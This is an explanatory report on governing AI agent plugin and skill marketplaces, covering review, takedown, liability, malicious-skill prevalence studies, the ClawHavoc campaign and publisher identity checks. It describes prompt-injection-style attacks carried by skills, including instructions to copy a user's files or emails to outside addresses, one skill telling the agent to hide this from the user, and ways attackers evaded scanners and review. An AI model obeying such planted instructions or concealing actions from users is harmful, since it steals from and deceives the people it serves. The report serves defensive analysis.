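# Governing Marketplaces of Agent Plugins and Tools: Review, Takedown and Liability

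## What agent marketplaces distribute and who runs them

An agent marketplace is a catalogue where people find and install add-ons for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files or calling online services. Outside developers write the add-ons, which may be free. The main forms are skills, MCP servers and plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A plugin is a package of skills, MCP servers or both. "Tools" is the collective word for all three, although developers also use it for a single function that a server offers.

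*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) begins the history with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024. ChatGPT could send only requests of a declared type to the plugin provider's own server. No outside code ran on the user's machine, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Few developers or users adopted the system, and today's plugins share little with it beyond the name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and the skill format in October 2025. Several dozen agent products have since adopted the skill format, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) cites crawls of one marketplace that counted 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

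### From installation to the first action

Anthropic explains skills using an example that reads PDF files. The skill's folder holds a SKILL.md file, a separate file on filling in forms, reference notes and a script. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only SKILL.md, with a name and a description in its header.

To install the skill in an agent on a laptop, the user copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. Copying the folder doesn't run any code. When the agent next starts, it loads the skill's name and description, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments), into the system prompt, which is the text the model receives before anything the user types. If the user then asks for a summary of a PDF, the request matches the description, so the agent opens SKILL.md with an ordinary command. This adds the skill's instructions, including a few lines of sample code for extracting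 text, to the text the model is working from. The agent runs similar code on the user's file, the first action the skill has guided, and writes the summary.

The agent does not open the form-filling file because the user did not ask for a form. If the task had needed the bundled script, the agent would have run it and received only the output. Keeping the script's code out of the model's context saves tokens, but it also means that the model does not ordinarily read the code it runs.

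An MCP server could do the same job. The publisher would write a program with one function, say `extract_text`, that takes a file name and returns the text. When the agent connects, it receives the function's name, description and input format, and it sends a structured request when the user asks for a summary. A server running on the user's machine may have the same system access as the user. A server hosted by the publisher receives only what the agent sends, but the publisher keeps the code and can change it at any time.

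A plugin can bundle a skill and a server together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typing an install command opens a panel that lists what the plugin would add. For plugins from third-party marketplaces, the panel sometimes cannot list the parts until the plugin is installed. Anthropic advises users to read the panel before installing because a plugin can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session without the model first selecting them as relevant.

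### Whose authority a tool uses

Installing a skill grants it no new privileges but lets its author direct an agent that already has them. According to Pandey and colleagues, the skill runs inside the agent's existing session, with the agent's access to the command line, files, network and credentials. A hostile skill makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own legitimate authority at an outsider's direction.

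To measure how much of this authority skills draw on, the team had a language model read the complete bundles of 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands, 35% that it could read files, 31% that it could write files, 31% that it could send data over the network, and 13% that it could use credentials. These figures describe what the skills could do, and most of these skills are probably harmless. The sample left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the figures are not rates for either marketplace as a whole.

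A phone's operating system confines an app to its own storage, and the app must ask before it reads the user's contacts or turns on the camera. A browser extension declares the permissions it wants, and the browser withholds the rest. The skill format has a similar-looking field, `allowed-tools`, but in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for the functions it names and leaves every other function available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared anything in that field, and 59% of those understated what the bundle could do. Developers of phone apps and browser extensions tend instead to request more permissions than they need, because the platform blocks whatever they did not request.

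Skills most closely resemble code libraries, which also run with the full rights of the program that calls them. But a programmer decides where to call a library, and its behaviour is fixed in code, whereas an agent decides from a short description when a skill applies and works out many of the steps itself.

How much a tool can reach also depends on where the agent runs. On Anthropic's API, the PDF skill would run in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, it would have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, though Anthropic has since added optional isolation. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, can execute shell commands, change files and make network requests. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) judges that, unless the user confines OpenClaw, the "blast radius is basically your entire system". When an MCP server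 connects an agent to an online account, the agent's reach depends on the account's permissions. Claude, for example, inherits the user's permissions in any service it uses through what Anthropic calls a connector.

Users consent to a skill once, at the start. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a weaponised skill to run live ransomware. Once the user had approved it, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

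### Harm written in plain language

One more sentence in the PDF skill's SKILL.md could ask the agent to send a copy of each document to an outside address "for archiving". The agent would do this with the same network command it uses for legitimate work, so the folder would contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. Careless instructions can also do damage, such as a vague request to clear out old files.

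Prompt injection, a related attack that security researchers already knew about, hides commands in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. A defender can try to make the agent treat the page as data and ignore any commands in it. This is much harder with a skill, because the whole file consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. MCP keeps a partial boundary between data and instructions, since the model fills in the fields of a declared function, but the model still reads the function's description as text.

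Marketplace rules have begun to regulate such text as they do a plugin's behaviour. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar publishers from using descriptions and other metadata to seek secrets, override safeguards or conceal behaviour, even if the instructions are encoded. They also bar descriptions that steer the model towards the publisher's own plugin over others. Attackers have combined text and code, as in the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, which spread credential-stealing skills through ClawHub.

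### Who can see and stop what

Several parties stand between a tool's author and the person it might harm, and each has only partial information about the tool. The publisher, the person or organisation that submits the tool, knows most about it and can correct or withdraw it. The code host, such as GitHub or the package registries npm and PyPI, stores the files. It can scan a package and delete it, which stops new downloads, but it does not see what an agent later does with the contents. A tool that runs on the publisher's own server may have no outside code host.

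The marketplace operator runs the catalogue and decides what to list. It sees submissions and complaints, and can refuse, label or hide a listing or ban the account behind it. It can test a remote server's responses without seeing the code.

The agent vendor makes the agent that people install tools into, and its software is running when a harmful action would occur. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. But Anthropic notes that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless sandboxing is on.

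An employer that deploys the agent can use Anthropic's managed settings to further limit which marketplaces and MCP servers its staff may use, and staff cannot override these limits. A policy file on a laptop, however, does not apply to sessions running in Anthropic's cloud. The user sees the listing, the installation panel and any prompts that appear, and can decline or uninstall. The user can often bypass the catalogue, for instance by entering an MCP server's web address directly into Claude.

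One organisation may fill several of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI each make agents and run directories for them, and the OpenClaw project does the same with ClawHub. The MCP Registry, by contrast, belongs to a working group within the MCP project.

### Four ways to run a catalogue

| Model | Current example | Who gets a listing | What the operator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive registry | MCP Registry | Anyone who controls the GitHub account or web domain in the tool's name | Ownership of the name and the format of the entry |
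| Open marketplace with scanning | ClawHub | Any publisher whose release clears the upload checks | Instructions, files and declared permissions, mostly by automated scan |
| Reviewed directory | ChatGPT and Claude directories | Publishers whose submission the operator accepts | Compliance with listing rules, by automated checks and review |
| Private company allowlist | GitHub Copilot's enterprise setting | Sources that the employer names | Whatever the employer decides to check |

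The MCP Registry stores information about servers, not their code. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the project behind the standard, a weather server's code is on npm and its registry entry records its name, version and location. The project leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries, and it expects those marketplaces, rather than agents, to be the registry's main users. The registry's maintainers can remove malicious entries manually. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened the registry as a preview in September 2025, and it is still in preview.

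On ClawHub, several scanners examine each release, and users see two results. The audit status, from Pass to Malicious, is advice on how to react. The risk level describes how much power the tool would have if it worked as intended. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might therefore get a Review status and a Medium risk level with no suspicion of malice. The scan mainly checks whether the name, stated purpose and requested access fit the contents. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* states that good results do not guarantee a release is free of risk.

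OpenAI accepts plugins for its directory, which ChatGPT and Codex share, only from individuals or organisations whose identity it has verified. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher uploads the package, resolves any automated findings and submits it for review. Claude's directory lists both verified connectors, which Anthropic reviews for security, reliability and compatibility, and community connectors, which only have to pass automated checks, according to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*. Anthropic cautions elsewhere that verification is not a security audit. It also does not require publishers to prove that they own the web domain involved. The MCP Registry does require this, though it is otherwise more permissive.

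A company can add an allowlist on top of the other three. GitHub (2026) introduced its version as a public preview in June. Once an enterprise names its approved marketplaces, Copilot installs plugins only from those. A company can also run a private catalogue (a subregistry in MCP terms) that copies selected public entries and adds internal servers.

Operators limit what they promise about the tools they list. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria but does not security-audit or manage any MCP server. OpenClaw says in *Moderation and Account Safety* that it has no role in maintaining or patching other people's code. Someone who loses files or money through a listed tool may find that the publisher is anonymous and that everyone else in the chain has promised little. This leaves operators and regulators to decide which of these arrangements keeps users safe and who should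 answer for the harm when it does not.

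## Estimating how many listed tools are harmful

To decide how much checking a marketplace needs, an operator must first estimate how many of its listings are harmful. Published estimates for agent skills range from about one in a thousand to more than one in four. Much of this spread arises because researchers count different things under similar names, and most of the rest because they looked in different places and at different times.

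A tool is vulnerable if it has a weakness that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. A skill that downloads a code library without fixing the version is vulnerable, because someone could later publish a poisoned version. A tool is suspicious if a scanner or reviewer has flagged it and nobody has yet established why it behaves as it does. It is malicious if its author built it to work against the person who installs it. The same code can fall into any of these groups. A script that sends an access key over the network may be logging in to a service the user asked for, exposing the key through carelessness, or stealing it.

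The one-in-four figure is the share of skills with a vulnerability, not the share that attack their users. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills collected in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp, two catalogues that index files kept on GitHub. Of the 31,132 skills left after filtering, 26.1% matched at least one of 14 patterns. The team used "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and merely risky patterns alike, because its method could not reliably tell them apart. Allowing for measurement error and variation in the model's verdicts, the team put the true rate between 23% and 30%. In a subsample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was a library dependency with no fixed version. Only 5.2% of the full set had a high-severity pattern, which the team took as a strong sign of malice, although these patterns include collecting keys from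 the user's settings, which honest skills sometimes do.

The share of tools flagged as suspicious depends on how readily a scanner raises an alarm. Cisco's Skill Scanner failed 16.74% of the skills in *Context Matters* (2026), and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that scanners rarely agree on which ClawHub skills to flag. Pandey and colleagues calculated a threat rate of 5.4% for their 6,309 listings. Such figures can help an operator plan its reviewers' workload, but they are poor estimates of how many attackers it is hosting.

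### From 98,380 skills to 157

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm which suspicious skills were harmful. Yi Liu is a first author of both studies. In January 2026 the team crawled the same two catalogues and collected 98,380 skills from 11,246 GitHub repositories. The crawl left out MCP servers, private skills and the agent vendors' own collections.

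The team began with static analysis, examining files without running them. Text-matching rules searched the scripts for warning signs such as code that downloads and runs another program. A language model checked the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide directions. These checks flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. The team excluded the other 94,093 as probably harmless.

Next, the team ran each flagged skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded its network traffic and file access and held fake passwords and keys as bait. They gave each skill 60 seconds and invoked it several times with different requests. The researchers looked for runtime indicators, such as the fake keys leaving the machine, a connection to an address the skill's documentation did not mention, or an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. They found at least one indicator in 762 skills.

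Two researchers then independently read the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed 157 as malicious, counting a skill only when both rated malice at least probable. The catalogues have since removed all 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal functions look alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The malicious skills included a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the machine and an email skill that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The email skill told the agent not to mention this to the user, which gave the paper its title.

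The 157 malicious skills found make up 0.16% of the 98,380 skills, or one in 627. The true rate is at least this high, because the team's main check of the 94,093 unflagged skills covered only the 150 it needed as harmless examples for a test set. It checked those 150 by hand, after replacing 12 on which the reviewers disagreed. Even a random sample of 150 with no malicious skills could not rule out a malicious rate of 2% among the unflagged skills, which would be nearly 1,900 more malicious skills.

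The sandbox also missed some attacks. The team re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills it had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them to be attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. Extrapolated, that adds about 78 skills and brings the rate to 0.24%. The team labelled a further 93.2% "dormant", meaning they had triggers the sandbox had not set off. Counting all of those as malware would raise the rate to about 4%, 25 times the published one. That is hard to believe, because the same researchers had found most of the 605 unconfirmed skills with runtime indicators to be legitimate, and skills with no indicator should be even less suspect. "Dormant" probably includes a lot of ordinary code that runs only under certain conditions.

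Some attacks leave nothing harmful in a tool's files for a reviewer to find. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 demonstration in which Air Security researchers published a clean skill that sent the agent to a documentation page they controlled, then added harmful instructions to the page after the skill had passed review. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about 12%, rely on outside instructions that could change in this way. Those skills are vulnerable, but whether any are malicious depends on what their developers do next.

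### ClawHavoc

While that study's crawl was under way, a much denser outbreak began on ClawHub, which the study did not cover. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

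*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, covered all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It classed 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which Koi disclosed and named in the report.

The skills came with long, professional-looking documentation, sometimes 500 to 700 lines, which Antiy thinks an AI wrote. A "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program as a requirement. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open. Mac users were told to paste a terminal command that fetched a program from the attackers' server. Most of the skill folders held little besides text, and the damage began when someone followed the instructions.

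On Macs the program was Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It asked for the user's system password in a fake dialogue, then copied saved passwords, browser cookies, Telegram chats, documents, the keys used to log in to servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes. On a machine running an agent, the attackers could also steal the keys to every service the user had connected. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posing as YouTube utilities and 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own, along with fake automatic updaters. Of the six skills outside the main campaign, two hid a back door in working code, and one, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

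On 3 February the project said it had removed the skills by hand. Two days later Antiy reported that at least 1,184 malicious packages had appeared on ClawHub over its history, from twelve accounts. The account hightower6eu was responsible for 677 and a second account for 390. Another 60 packages, all from one account, were still available. By 16 February Koi's total had risen to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills that ClawHub's scanning, added after the campaign, had not blocked. One skill's author had padded its files past the scanners' size limit.

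### The counts side by side

Several other teams measured ClawHub at about the same time and got very different answers. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub's history and found a critical issue in 13.4%. They confirmed 76 as malicious by hand, but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Their report is dated 5 February, though it appeared as a paper only in May. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, classed 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious. By contrast, Unit 42 cites a report by the antivirus company Bitdefender that put the malicious share of its sample at about 17%.

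The largest scan, published in June by Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) as *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, covered 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. A small language model first picked out the passages in each skill that it attended to most strongly as instructions, and a larger model then judged the top five. The researchers set the threshold high enough that no harmless skill in their calibration set was flagged. This reduced sensitivity, the share of harmful items that a check flags, and in the laboratory the system caught 11 of 21 planted attacks.

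Two authors then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools and 27 were false alarms, and they could not settle the other 121. Of the malicious skills, 49 were openly labeled with words such as "stealer" in their titles, and the authors suspect that people uploaded these for testing. The other 82 were disguised as ordinary tools. One was described as preparing projects for deployment but uploaded every password and key it found in them. The paper reports 83% precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, but this figure excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359 flagged skills.

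| Source | Date | Sample | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp | At least one of 14 weakness patterns | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues | Sandbox evidence, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 skills, all of ClawHub | Malicious in the company's audit | 341 (11.9%) |
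| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 skills from ClawHub's history | Critical issue in an automated scan | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's history, total size not given | Malicious packages | 1,184 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 skills from ClawHub | "Likely malicious" | 49 (1.9%) |
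| Koi | 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious, running total | 824 (under 7.7%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | June 2026 | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | Malicious, agreed by two reviewers | 131 (0.10%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | June 2026 | The same 134,934 | Malicious and disguised as benign | 82 (0.06%) |

The two large studies used different detectors on different catalogues, and both found about one confirmed malicious skill in a thousand. Because both methods miss attacks, that is a reasonable lower bound for a big catalogue in a quiet period. The early February figures from ClawHub describe a small marketplace during an attack. By the June study, ClawHub had grown more than tenfold, and its confirmed rate was 48 in 30,228, or 0.16%. The project's clean-up and new scanning probably lowered the rate, but so did the catalogue's growth, and the June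 detector was set to flag only the clearest cases. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

Nearly all the evidence concerns skills. For MCP servers, Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early work that found 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% had "tool poisoning", meaning hidden instructions in the descriptions of a server's functions.

### How one campaign moves the rate

Koi's rate of 11.9% comes almost entirely from the ClawHavoc campaign. Without the campaign's 335 skills, the rate would be 0.24% (6 malicious skills out of 2,522). Two weeks later, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but its rate had fallen by about a third because honest publishers were also arriving quickly.

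The January study has a similar skew. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, each imitating a different brand and all sharing 26 identical lines of text. The confirmed rate was 0.19% on skillsmp and 0.08% on skills.rest. Without that publisher, the skillsmp rate falls to 0.07%, slightly below that of skills.rest. A regulator who compared the catalogues on the published figures would rank skillsmp as worse because of a single attacker.

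An attacker can generate hundreds of variations of one malicious skill with very little effort, so the number of malicious listings reflects automation more than the number of attackers. Counting accounts helps correct for this. Two accounts produced 90% of the packages in Antiy's total, so blocking those two early would have helped more than a large improvement in checking individual skills. But account counts can also be misleading, since Etteib and colleagues found five clusters of skills from seemingly unrelated authors that shared the same attackers' infrastructure.

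### What biases the figures

A crawl of live listings misses tools that the operator or author has already deleted. Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped 7,353 skills, 17% of their initial collection, because the repositories had disappeared, and they acknowledge that malicious skills were probably over-represented among them. The size of the undercount depends on when the crawl runs. Only 8 of the 76 skills that the Snyk team confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub when it published, so a survey of live listings that week would have found about a tenth of them.

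Copies complicate both the count of harmful skills and the count of all skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before calculating their rate. The Snyk team counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if someone republished it under a new name or account, as attackers often do. Antiy's count of 1,184 packages may include several versions of the same skill, which could explain part of the gap between its total and Koi's 341.

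Many of these counts come from companies that sell protection. Koi's report introduces the company's own skill checker and ends with an invitation to discuss its commercial product. Antiy recommends its own security software, and Snyk its scanner. Zenity (2026) announced that it had found "dozens" of malicious skills in the press release that launched its scanning service. These companies have little reason to publicise months when they find little, so their reports will tend to cluster around outbreaks. The findings may still be accurate, and some are easy to check because Koi published the names of all 341 skills and Antiy the names of the twelve accounts. Academic teams have a similar but weaker interest, since they are usually presenting their own detector.

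Download counts are the least reliable figures. The Snyk team warns that attackers can inflate them, and according to Li and colleagues, those behind ClawHavoc did so to push their skills above legitimate ones in the rankings. In a February test on skills.sh, researchers at the security company Mitiga inflated the download count and reputation score of a skill they had built to copy a developer's code. Legitimate automated systems also add to the totals, because a build server that reinstalls a skill for every job may register a new download each time.

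### Which figures to track

An operator or regulator would learn most of what it needs to know from three figures: confirmed malicious listings, installations before removal, and harm to users.

To measure the rate of confirmed malicious listings, the operator should fix a written definition and use everything published in the period as the denominator, including what it has since deleted. It should report listings, accounts and suspected campaigns separately. It also needs to check some skills that no scanner has flagged, since otherwise it will only learn about attacks its scanners already recognise. At a true rate of 0.16%, a random sample of 10,000 skills would contain about 16 malicious ones. The reviewers who checked the scanner in the December study spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so a sample of that size would take one reviewer 2,500 to 5,000 hours. Sampling new accounts more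 heavily and weighting the results to correct for it would reduce the reviewing time.

The number of times a harmful tool was installed before its removal measures exposure, which the number of harmful listings hardly reflects. In its June demonstration, Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with one skill. Li and colleagues report that a credential-stealing campaign on skills.sh accumulated more than 1.7 million installations in July. Etteib and colleagues had flagged none of the 2,512 skills they scanned from that marketplace. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers kept their skills clean until they had built up trust, then added the harmful instructions. According to the same article, the 1.7 million figure is a total of downloads and does not show how many different people the campaign reached.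 An operator could measure exposure better by counting distinct accounts or machines, recording when a listing became harmful, and excluding earlier installations.

Almost nothing is known about harm to users. None of these studies counts the people who lost passwords, money or data in a real attack. The 60 ClawHavoc packages that Antiy found still available had 14,285 downloads in total, but a download did no damage unless someone then followed the false setup instructions, and some of the downloads may have been fake. The number of victims could be in the thousands or close to zero. Victims are unlikely to come forward unprompted, because someone whose wallet empties weeks later has little reason to connect the loss with a video-summarising skill. An operator that keeps installation records could ask everyone who installed a confirmed malicious skill what happened. The services whose keys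 the attackers stole could report how many of those keys someone later tried to use.

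## Checking who may publish

Only twelve accounts were behind ClawHavoc, so operators have good reason to check publishers as well as code. They can require a minimum account age, proof that the publisher controls a domain or code account, a verified legal identity, a fee or a signed contract. Each makes a publishing account harder to get. The stronger ones also make a ban harder to evade, because a new legal identity is much harder to get than a new email address.

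### Account age and control of a name

ClawHub now requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old, according to OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. In May 2026, ClawHub's documentation still set the minimum at one week. A fix in ClawHub's *0.19.0* (2026) ties the age check to GitHub's permanent account number, since users can change their usernames.

Passing this check proves only that somebody opened the account at least two weeks ago. Most honest developers already have an older account, so the rule delays only newcomers. An attacker who plans ahead can open twelve accounts in an afternoon and use them all two weeks later. The rule probably helps most during an outbreak, when an attacker who has just lost an account needs a replacement immediately. OpenClaw rates the check "Medium".

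The MCP Registry instead checks that a publisher controls the name on the listing. Only someone who logs in to GitHub as alice can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and only someone who controls example.com can publish under `com.example`. To prove control of a domain, the publisher places a public key in the domain's DNS records (the settings that direct its traffic) or in a file on its website, then signs in with the matching private key.

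Names that belong to a GitHub organisation need more careful checks, because the organisation may have many members. The Model Context Protocol registry used to let any member publish, so a junior member could overwrite the organisation's servers. It now accepts only an Owner. This has made publishing harder for honest publishers, because the registry's ordinary GitHub login cannot read organisation roles. An Owner has to publish through an automated GitHub workflow or a specially created access token instead.

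The check is cheap for everyone to pass. A GitHub account is free and a domain usually costs about ten dollars a year, so an attacker can easily afford twelve of either. But the attacker cannot publish under a domain that belongs to someone else, which protects users who know the real company's domain and look at it before installing.

### Legal identity, fees and contracts

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* set out individual verification for developers who publish under a personal name and business verification for those who publish under a company's name. The directory displays the verified name. For a plugin with an MCP server, the publisher must also prove control of the server's domain by hosting a token there. The web addresses in any listing must identify the same publisher. Someone posing as a known company would have to get past these checks.

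Legal verification shows that someone presented acceptable details for a real person or company. An honest publisher spends some time on the paperwork and gives up anonymity, which is a serious loss for people who write software under a pseudonym for their own safety. An attacker needs twelve identities and cannot reuse any of them after a ban if the operator keeps proper records.

Apple has long charged developers $99 a year and Google Play a single payment of $25, and both also check identity. A fee alone proves little except that the publisher has a working means of payment. A company will hardly notice it, but it may deter a student who wants to give away one small skill. An attacker with twelve accounts pays it twelve times, possibly with stolen cards. The best argument for a fee may be that it can fund reviewers.

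At the far end, the operator deals with each publisher individually. GitHub runs its own catalogue of MCP servers, separate from the MCP Registry. Its guide *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the registry first and then email GitHub's partnerships team to ask for inclusion. OpenAI allows server addresses that differ from customer to customer only for developers with whom it has "an established relationship". Neither arrangement necessarily involves a negotiated contract, but both depend on the operator's staff knowing the publisher. A full contract also gives the operator someone to sue and sets out who pays for damage. Negotiating one may take an honest company weeks and some legal fees, and requiring one shuts out most individuals. Someone running twelve fake companies would have to convince the operator's staff each time, and they might well notice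 that the applications look alike.

### Google's rule for Android developers

Android will soon be a test case for requiring developers to identify themselves even if they don't use the platform's store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers whose apps are sideloaded, meaning installed from other stores or directly from a website, would also have to verify their identity and register their apps. The first timeline covered any app installed on a certified Android device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026, and in other countries from 2027 (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

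Google then limited the first stage to participating stores, in a note dated 29 September 2026 and added to Android Developers Blog's *Android developer verification* (2026). The rule took effect in the four countries the next day, on devices running Android 7 or later. It covers seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and those of Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and vivo. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that Google will begin the global rollout with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extend it to all sources of apps over several months. The rule therefore does not yet cover apps downloaded from websites, which were the main reason for having it.

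Most developers have had little to do because Google registered 99% of the apps on Google Play automatically, according to Forsythe's *Android developer verification* (2026). Google gave developers until 30 September to register the rest or have them removed worldwide. It says registered apps account for "over 99%" of all Android installations. The remaining 1% probably includes much of the malware, along with many hobby projects and open-source apps.

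As evidence, Google cites an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. The announcement does not specify whether the ratio refers to apps or installations. The ratio also cannot show how much of the gap comes from anonymity, because the two channels differ in other ways. Google reviews Play apps and can remove them, and people who sideload may take more risks in general. Google argues more specifically that anonymous developers can return after each ban to "repeatedly spread harm". This is plausible, but Google has not published figures on repeat offenders alongside the argument. The rollout should eventually provide better evidence if Google reports malware rates from websites before and after the rule reaches them.

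Open-source groups object to the programme's burden on developers and to the power it gives Google. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, says developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of the private key with which they sign apps, and a list of all current and future app identifiers. It argues that a developer could no longer share an app with friends without Google's approval. It also quotes F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, as calling the rule an "existential threat". F-Droid distributes the work of many independent authors and can't make them register. If an author refuses, or has lost interest in an old app, most users may lose an easy way to install it.

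Google has responded with exceptions. Students and hobbyists can open a free account with only an email address and share apps with up to 20 devices. Android Developers' *Android developer verification* offers a guide to registering apps on open-source registries. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps from a connected computer, or by turning on a setting Google calls the advanced flow. The advanced flow involves opening the developer options, confirming that nobody is applying pressure, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. The delay is a sensible defense against scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone.

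The campaign's statement that there is "no opt-out" is therefore wrong. But a day's wait will put off many ordinary users, and an app that only determined people can install loses most of its audience. The objection about power also still applies, since Google decides what the exceptions are. It would apply much less to ClawHub or OpenAI's directory checking their own publishers, because developers can publish elsewhere. It would apply to an agent vendor that blocked every tool from an unverified publisher, wherever the user found it.

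### How identity checks fail

An attacker who steals a publisher's login also gets the account's age, its verified name and sometimes its domain. The worst use of a stolen account is to push a malicious update to people who already trust the tool. Operators can reduce the number of logins worth stealing, as the MCP Registry did when it restricted organisation names to Owners. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes how plugin developers can have ClawHub accept some releases from a named GitHub workflow, so they don't need to store a long-lived, password-like token for those releases.

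Rented accounts are harder to detect than stolen ones. The account holder passes verification with their own identity, then lets someone else publish in return for a share of the money. The operator has a real person's details, but that person may know nothing about the code and have too little money to be worth suing. Attackers can get through business verification in a similar way, because a company register records that a firm exists, and they can form one with a paid stand-in as director and abandon it after the campaign. EU law requires some online marketplaces to collect traders' details, and attackers can use the same methods there.

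Brand impersonation, which the ClawHavoc attackers used widely, requires neither a stolen account nor a false document. Namespace checks only partly prevent it. Only the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example`, but anyone can register a free username like example-official, or buy a similar domain, and legitimately pass the check. The MCP Registry limits the length and format of free-text fields, but a publisher can still mention a brand there.

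ClawHub rejects a plugin whose name starts with another publisher's handle, and it bars words such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" from a skill's topic labels. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* also forbids impersonating a skill's original author and switching accounts to evade a ban. If someone takes a company's name, the company can open a public claim with proof of ownership, and users can report impersonation. These remedies leave the work to the victim after the listing has appeared. An operator could instead hold any new listing that uses a well-known company's name until that company's verified account confirms it. This would also hold up some honest tools, because a skill for working with a company's product has good reason to mention the company.

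Even a perfect identity check establishes only who published a tool, and a verified company can ship a carelessly written skill as easily as an anonymous hobbyist can. Identity becomes useful once someone has found a problem. Unit 42 describes one publisher account that put the same malicious payload into most of its skills, so a single confirmed case was a reason to pull the account's whole catalogue. With a legal identity on file, the operator can also check other accounts registered under the same name.

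### What twelve accounts would cost

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker wants twelve accounts for a campaign that will reach 1,000 real installations before the operator removes it. One installation in twenty leads to a theft, with an average of $400 stolen, so the campaign earns $20,000, or $20 per installation. Renting the malware costs $1,000, which leaves $19,000 to pay for accounts.

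An aged GitHub account costs $10 on the black market. A domain costs $20, including the time to set it up. A rented legal identity costs $200, plus a $100 fee if the marketplace charges one. A shell company good enough to win a contract costs $5,000, and one application in four succeeds, so each accepted company costs $20,000 on average.

| Rule | Cost per account | Cost of twelve | Profit or loss | Installations that repay one account |
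|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | $10 | $120 | $18,880 | 1 |
| Control of a domain | $20 | $240 | $18,760 | 1 |
| Verified identity | $200 | $2,400 | $16,600 | 10 |
| Verified identity and fee | $300 | $3,600 | $15,400 | 15 |
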